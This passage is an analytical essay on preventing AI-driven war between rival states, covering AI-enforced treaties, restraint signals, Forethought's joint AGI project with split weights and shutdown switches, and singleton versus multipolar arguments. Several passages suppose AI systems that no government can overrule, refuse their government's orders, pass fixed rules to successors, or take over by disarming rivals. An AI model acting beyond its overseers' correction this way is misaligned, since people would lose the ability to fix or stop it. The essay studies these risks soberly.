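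That requires someone to enforce the deal. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how AI might do it. In one of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI whose overriding aim is to uphold a treaty. Both countries replace their chips, at the same pace, with ones that run only treaty-compliant AI. Once they finish, neither government can break the treaty.

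If this worked, it would solve B's problem completely, because A's own machines would refuse a later president's order to attack. But an AI that neither government can overrule isn't controllable in the sense used here, and it might apply a badly written rule for ever. If A could correct the enforcer alone, it would be no use to B. A safer version would let the two governments change the enforcer only by acting together. They could then repair mistakes, although either might refuse to agree until it got something in return.

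| Task | What it needs | Who has to trust it | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An inspector nobody can tamper with, true records and a count of advanced chips | Both governments | Chip counts first, private inspection of models later |
| Finding a settlement | Honest information about what each side wants | Each government has to trust its adviser, and both have to trust any shared mediator | Now, in a basic form |
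| Enforcement | New chips everywhere and an AI that neither side can overrule alone | Both governments, for as long as the treaty lasts | Probably last |

Timing is a serious weakness. B attacked because of a forecast, so help would have to arrive before that forecast, which may come well before the weapon. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology for chips with built-in limits might still take "several years" to develop, and both countries would then have to replace their existing chips. AI could speed this up, but a system that could design an enforcement scheme both countries trust would probably be capable enough to frighten them.

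### What governments could check sooner

Cruder methods could buy time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model, and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how they are used. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Its drafters think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though better training methods could weaken it. They concede that the political will doesn't exist.

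*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also acknowledges that its proposed treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. The treaty would also create some openings for authoritarian rule, though its drafters think the present course creates more. They accept these drawbacks mainly because they fear a race to superintelligence. Controllable AI could make a treaty easier to check, but a government confident of controlling its AI would have less reason to accept the drawbacks and sign.

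In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear work needs distinctive buildings and has few civilian uses, so inspectors can examine weapons plants without examining the rest of the economy. But military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to examine nearly everything, including the secrets a state most wants to keep.

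Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to recognise. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree on watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Companies would have a selfish reason to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products and shut other companies out of their markets. These measures could prevent honest confusion, for example over whether a new data centre was being used to plan deliveries or target missiles. They would do less to stop a state from deliberately running a military model on civilian chips, which is what B fears.

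### Whether the stronger side can tie its own hands

A might not need a treaty if it could convince B that it would never use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could do this for rivals who fear that it will use AI to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". A promise alone is cheap, so they consider signals that cost something:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
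|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a visible gesture |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A long-running spending commitment |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it behaves | A deposit with a neutral country |

Sacrifices that a state bears whatever it does later are almost useless as signals of restraint. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100, a restrained one values it at nothing, and either would lose 20 if B launched a preventive attack. If a sacrifice of 10 would persuade B to hold back, both governments will make it, and B will learn nothing. If it would take a sacrifice of 30, only the aggressive government will make it, because it still expects to gain 70 overall, while the restrained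 one would rather risk the attack.

A deposit that A loses only if it attacks works much better. If the deposit is worth more than 100, even the aggressive government has nothing to gain from domination, so B doesn't need to know which kind it is dealing with. Patell and Guest give two reasons this is hard to arrange. The first is the shift in power. A trillion dollars is a huge deposit today but might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made a hundred times larger. A country that dominated the world would also have less reason to care about its reputation, and its voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy.

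The other reason is that intentions change. Even a president who stays in office may become more ambitious once domination looks easy. Nobody has ever held that much power, so past good behaviour is weak evidence about what a government would do with it.

One of their suggestions is to use AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. Unlike a cash deposit, which the United States would eventually get back, the chips could stay there indefinitely and remain useful. The United States might try to seize them, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival, which is harder than just attacking the rival.

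### Guarantees that remove the option of attack

A stronger approach is to make the attack impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A could build AI that lacks the abilities needed to overpower B, or AI that has them but refuses to use them even on its government's orders. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. A's harmless-looking research AI might also invent something that A could turn into a weapon. Or it might help to build a successor that doesn't refuse, so each system would have to build only successors with the same guarantee.

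A chain of AI systems that passed on its rules permanently would itself be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct AI that turns out to have the wrong aims. Patell and Guest also warn that people could use the same method to lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. As with an AI that enforces treaties, B won't be reassured by a guarantee that A can switch off, but if A can't switch it off, A has less control over its own AI.

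Weapons might be easier to restrict than general AI. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after a rival attacks. Its owner would have reason to fake an attack so that it could fire first, and the rival would have reason to hide a real attack so that the shield stayed locked. A simpler rule is to disable a missile if it enters the rival's airspace, because the missile then needs to detect only its location, not who started the war. But the rival would still have to be confident that the owner had no ordinary missiles in reserve.

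Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to A's military data centres if sensors detect that A has struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a roughly similar mechanism, in which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would do A serious harm, and B might try to cause one just before attacking.

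The United States could take milder steps now. It could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI should behave, and give Congress more say over surprise attacks. A law modeled on a failed 2014 bill might not cover an AI-enabled first strike. That bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations expected to last more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might be over in hours and involve no human soldiers. These steps could also backfire, because other countries might take a sudden new rule about AI superweapons as a sign that the United States was about to have some.

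Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to demonstrate to a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might be enough, but nobody should count on them. Restraint is much more feasible when the rival is uncertain. Suppose B attacks only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A will use a decisive advantage against it. If B is certain that A will gain the advantage, A has to persuade B that the chance of A using it is no more than 10%. If B thinks there is only a 30% chance that A will gain it, A only has to persuade B that the chance of A then using it is no more than 33%.

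This conclusion is reasonable, and more hopeful than the simple version of the commitment problem suggests. If B expects to catch up, it also doesn't need to believe in A's restraint forever. But reassurance becomes harder as forecasts improve, so A should start while its rivals are still unsure that its lead will matter much, even though that is when A's own politicians will see the least reason to give anything up.

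### A month to write the rules

In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments stop at the critical moment and negotiate. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves extremely fast because it does much of the work of improving itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for such a period, dates the proposal to 26 January 2026 in its *Articles by William MacAskill*.

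Under the plan, the United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI work for one month once AI crossed an agreed threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, using test results and economic measures. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't use the time to steal models or take other aggressive action. The delegates would draft treaties on new weapons, the spread of powerful models, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers, and any other urgent issues.

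MacAskill wants the threshold to come before any country is far ahead, so that threats from the others still matter, but late enough for AI to help with the drafting. A leader with more than a month's advantage would still be ahead after the pause, and the pause would give rivals a reason not to attack or steal from it. The current months-long American lead is probably long enough for this.

A month is very short, though, given that the experts writing rules on autonomous weapons have two years. The convention could succeed only if diplomats had written most of the text beforehand, and MacAskill expects the prospect of a convention to encourage them to do so. Other countries would also have to prove within days that they had paused. The panel's announcement is also risky, because it would give B an official forecast that A was about to become far more powerful, and B could panic if the talks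 failed.

The treaties would also need to hold after the United States resumed work. MacAskill accepts that the country might have most of the power by then, but replies that it could choose to honour the agreements or include a way to enforce them, such as having several countries develop AGI together.

### One project with many owners

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, an American-led international organisation that built communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would ban all training of the most advanced AI outside the project. They would hire one or more existing companies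 to build the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could outvote everyone else on ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as changing the AI's basic aims or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so the United States could block them but couldn't pass them alone.

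Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the weights unless six founders agreed.

The founders' allies would have some bargaining power over Washington, because they could offer money and talent and threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. This makes the plan less naive than it looks, although such threats are far outside normal behaviour between allies. MacAskill thinks the threats would be credible only if the governments making them expected to lose nearly all their influence otherwise.

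The project could end the race among its members, but it may not include China. Forethought would encourage China to join as an ordinary member and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Countries that stayed out but stopped training advanced models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. That promise has the same weakness as A's promise to B. A much larger Western project with a longer lead might also frighten the Chinese government more than several competing companies do.

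A shutdown switch in Beijing might reassure China more than one in London. It would give China a peaceful alternative to sabotage, but China could also use it to extract concessions or halt the project at the worst moment. The founders would have to decide whether they preferred that risk to the threat of a Chinese missile attack on the project. They would probably refuse to give China the switch, much as rivals discussing the Baruch Plan refused to put their security in each other's hands.

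### The case for a single authority

A successful project might end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this could happen if alignment works. The project's board would decide the AI's purpose. If the AI improved rapidly, it could build an army, disarm everybody else or prevent anyone from building a rival, and the board would decide whether to give any of that power back. The board would have this power only if it could control the AI.

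The project would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton. A good singleton would address the coordination problem. It could inspect A's data centres without asking permission and punish A's next government for breaking a promise. B would have no need to attack, because an authority stronger than both states would enforce the deal.

Bostrom also hopes that a singleton could prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and stop competition from slowly producing a world that nobody wants. It might enforce only a few rules, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and otherwise leave countries to run themselves, so that most people would hardly notice it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that civilisation will eventually form a singleton, partly because of the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international organisations.

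That trend is weak evidence for the last step, since every earlier merger left the new group with outside rivals to unite against. A single authority wouldn't necessarily end the struggle for power. Countries with good governments have had civil wars, often over who would control the government. If whoever won the next election to a world council could rule everyone forever, the side that expected to lose would have the same reason to fight beforehand that B had.

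### Tyranny without an outside

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks world government could be worse than the dangers people want it to prevent. In a post for Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's fell to foreign armies after less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much less repressive after Mao. To last, such a regime has to keep finding successors who believe in it. But a regime with freer rivals can't cut its future leaders off from the outside world without falling behind, and what they see there weakens their belief in the regime.

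A totalitarian world government would have no rival states to outpace or invade it, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.005% a year. On Clauset's figures, the yearly chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is about a hundred times higher. But Caplan's estimate allows for the possibility that nobody ever unites humanity, so deliberate unification would raise it.

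Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for unification. In the same post, he said that nuclear war was the only disaster in the book he wrote his chapter for that gave him pause. This is less helpful to his side, because nuclear war is the disaster that the coordination argument predicts will result from division.

One of Caplan's readers replied that a world government would lack the foreign enemies that dictators use to justify emergency powers, and that a carefully designed constitution could balance its internal powers. Another reader answered that governments already ignore written limits, and would ignore them more readily if nobody could leave. The first reader has a point about foreign enemies, though a dictator could probably use domestic enemies to justify emergency powers instead.

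A single authority can also fail without becoming cruel. Bostrom notes that when one state adopts a ruinous economic policy, its people can move away, its neighbours may overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. If a world authority adopts the same policy, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Keeping many different societies inside the singleton would help, as long as the authority didn't impose its mistakes on all of them.

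Trying to create a single world authority could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force would be risky while other powers could still resist. An agreement would be better, but states would have to give up the weapons that protect them from a bad world government before that government had shown it could be trusted. Forethought expects even the prospect of a world government to make outsiders more likely to steal models, cut corners on safety or bomb data centres.

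Whether unification is safer than division depends heavily on how bad permanent tyranny would be. As a rough comparison with invented numbers, suppose a divided world has a 0.5% chance of catastrophic war each year, or 39% over a century. Suppose unification brings a 10% chance of such a war during the transition and, if that war doesn't happen, a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk from unification is 19%, so unification is better if the two outcomes are equally bad. But if permanent tyranny is four times as bad as the war, the expected harm from unification equals that of a 46% chance of war, and division is better. Caplan has written that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and anyone who agrees should accept a good deal of danger to avoid it.

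### Whether several centres of power are safer

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance that it will not share those values. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. These might protect people or join coalitions with others, as small countries do.

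They also explain that a single winner is likely when the first system can finish an attack before its rival has started and prepared a defence. If the rival is about 60 days behind, an attack takes six days and a defence takes three, the first system almost certainly wins. If the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30, the rival will nearly always be ready in time. Measures that shorten the leader's head start or slow attacks therefore help more centres of power survive.

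The thought experiment assumes that a few friendly systems can do a lot of good. With 20 independent systems, there is an 88% chance that at least one is friendly, but it is almost certain that at least one isn't. Having many systems is reassuring if one friendly system can protect everybody, but terrible if one hostile system can kill everybody. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that many superintelligences might fight long wars that kill human bystanders, and that a single system could be the better gamble if such wars were frequent. On balance, they still prefer several systems.

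Full control of AI removes much of the reason to prefer several centres. If every system does what its owner says, there is no need for good systems to balance bad ones. But the conflict between owners remains, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see this as the main drawback of having many centres. Someone who favoured several centres only because AI might have the wrong values should therefore favour them less if AI is controllable.

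But the owners may have bad values too. If any given government has a 30% chance of turning tyrannical, a world authority under one government has a 30% chance of becoming a world tyranny. With several independent powers, some would probably stay decent and could shelter refugees or support resistance.

Controllable AI would also make a tyrant much more secure. Past dictators needed soldiers to fire on crowds, clerks to keep records and guards to stay loyal. Any of them could refuse, and some regimes fell when enough of them did. Machines that always obey would remove that risk. They could also watch everyone, test the loyalty of possible heirs and carry out a dead ruler's instructions for centuries, which would largely solve the succession problem that Caplan thought had kept totalitarian regimes short. Perfect control therefore makes a singleton less likely to be ruled by a hostile machine,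 but harder to escape if its human rulers are bad.

### Dividing power inside an authority

There are options between rival states and one all-powerful ruler. An authority could be strong enough to stop a nuclear war while its power is too divided for any one person to use it for their own ends. It might be able to inspect advanced chips and shut down forbidden projects, but have no police force to control what people say or where they live.

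The joint project's divided weights show how this could work. Suppose each of the nine founding governments has an independent 20% chance of turning tyrannical. If one government controlled the AI, the chance of a tyrant getting it would be 20%. If six of the nine have to agree, the chance that at least six have turned tyrannical is only 0.3%. But requiring six to agree can also cause deadlock. If each government has a 20% chance of blocking any sensible proposal, four or more of them will block it about 9% of the time. That seems a good tradeoff for most decisions but could be disastrous in a crisis that lasted an hour.

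The protection would be weaker than this. The founders are close allies that might make the same mistakes, half of the computers would be on American soil, and the computers that run a model must be able to read it. An American president who seized those buildings while the AI was working might not need anyone else's part of the weights. Stopping the president would then require foreign shutdown switches that worked and someone in Tokyo or Berlin who was willing to use them.

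Forethought also recommends making the arrangement temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate after some years, as Intelsat did. Designing a world government in a hurry is a bad idea, and people might do it better later with the help of advanced AI. The countries' voting weights would stay fixed in the meantime so that no country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. A temporary arrangement gives each member a reason to keep the others honest, but the deadline could also tempt whoever is strongest to seize power before it arrives.

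Forethought would give control to democracies rather than to every country, partly because Washington is more likely to agree to that. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. Limiting control to democracies makes sense as protection against tyranny, but it leaves the most dangerous rivalry, between the United States and China, in place. Nine friendly governments could stop one another from misusing AI and still frighten a nuclear-armed China that had no vote. A narrower authority that included both Washington and Beijing, with power over little more than chips and weapons that could disarm a nuclear state, would do more to prevent a war between them, though less to spread democracy.
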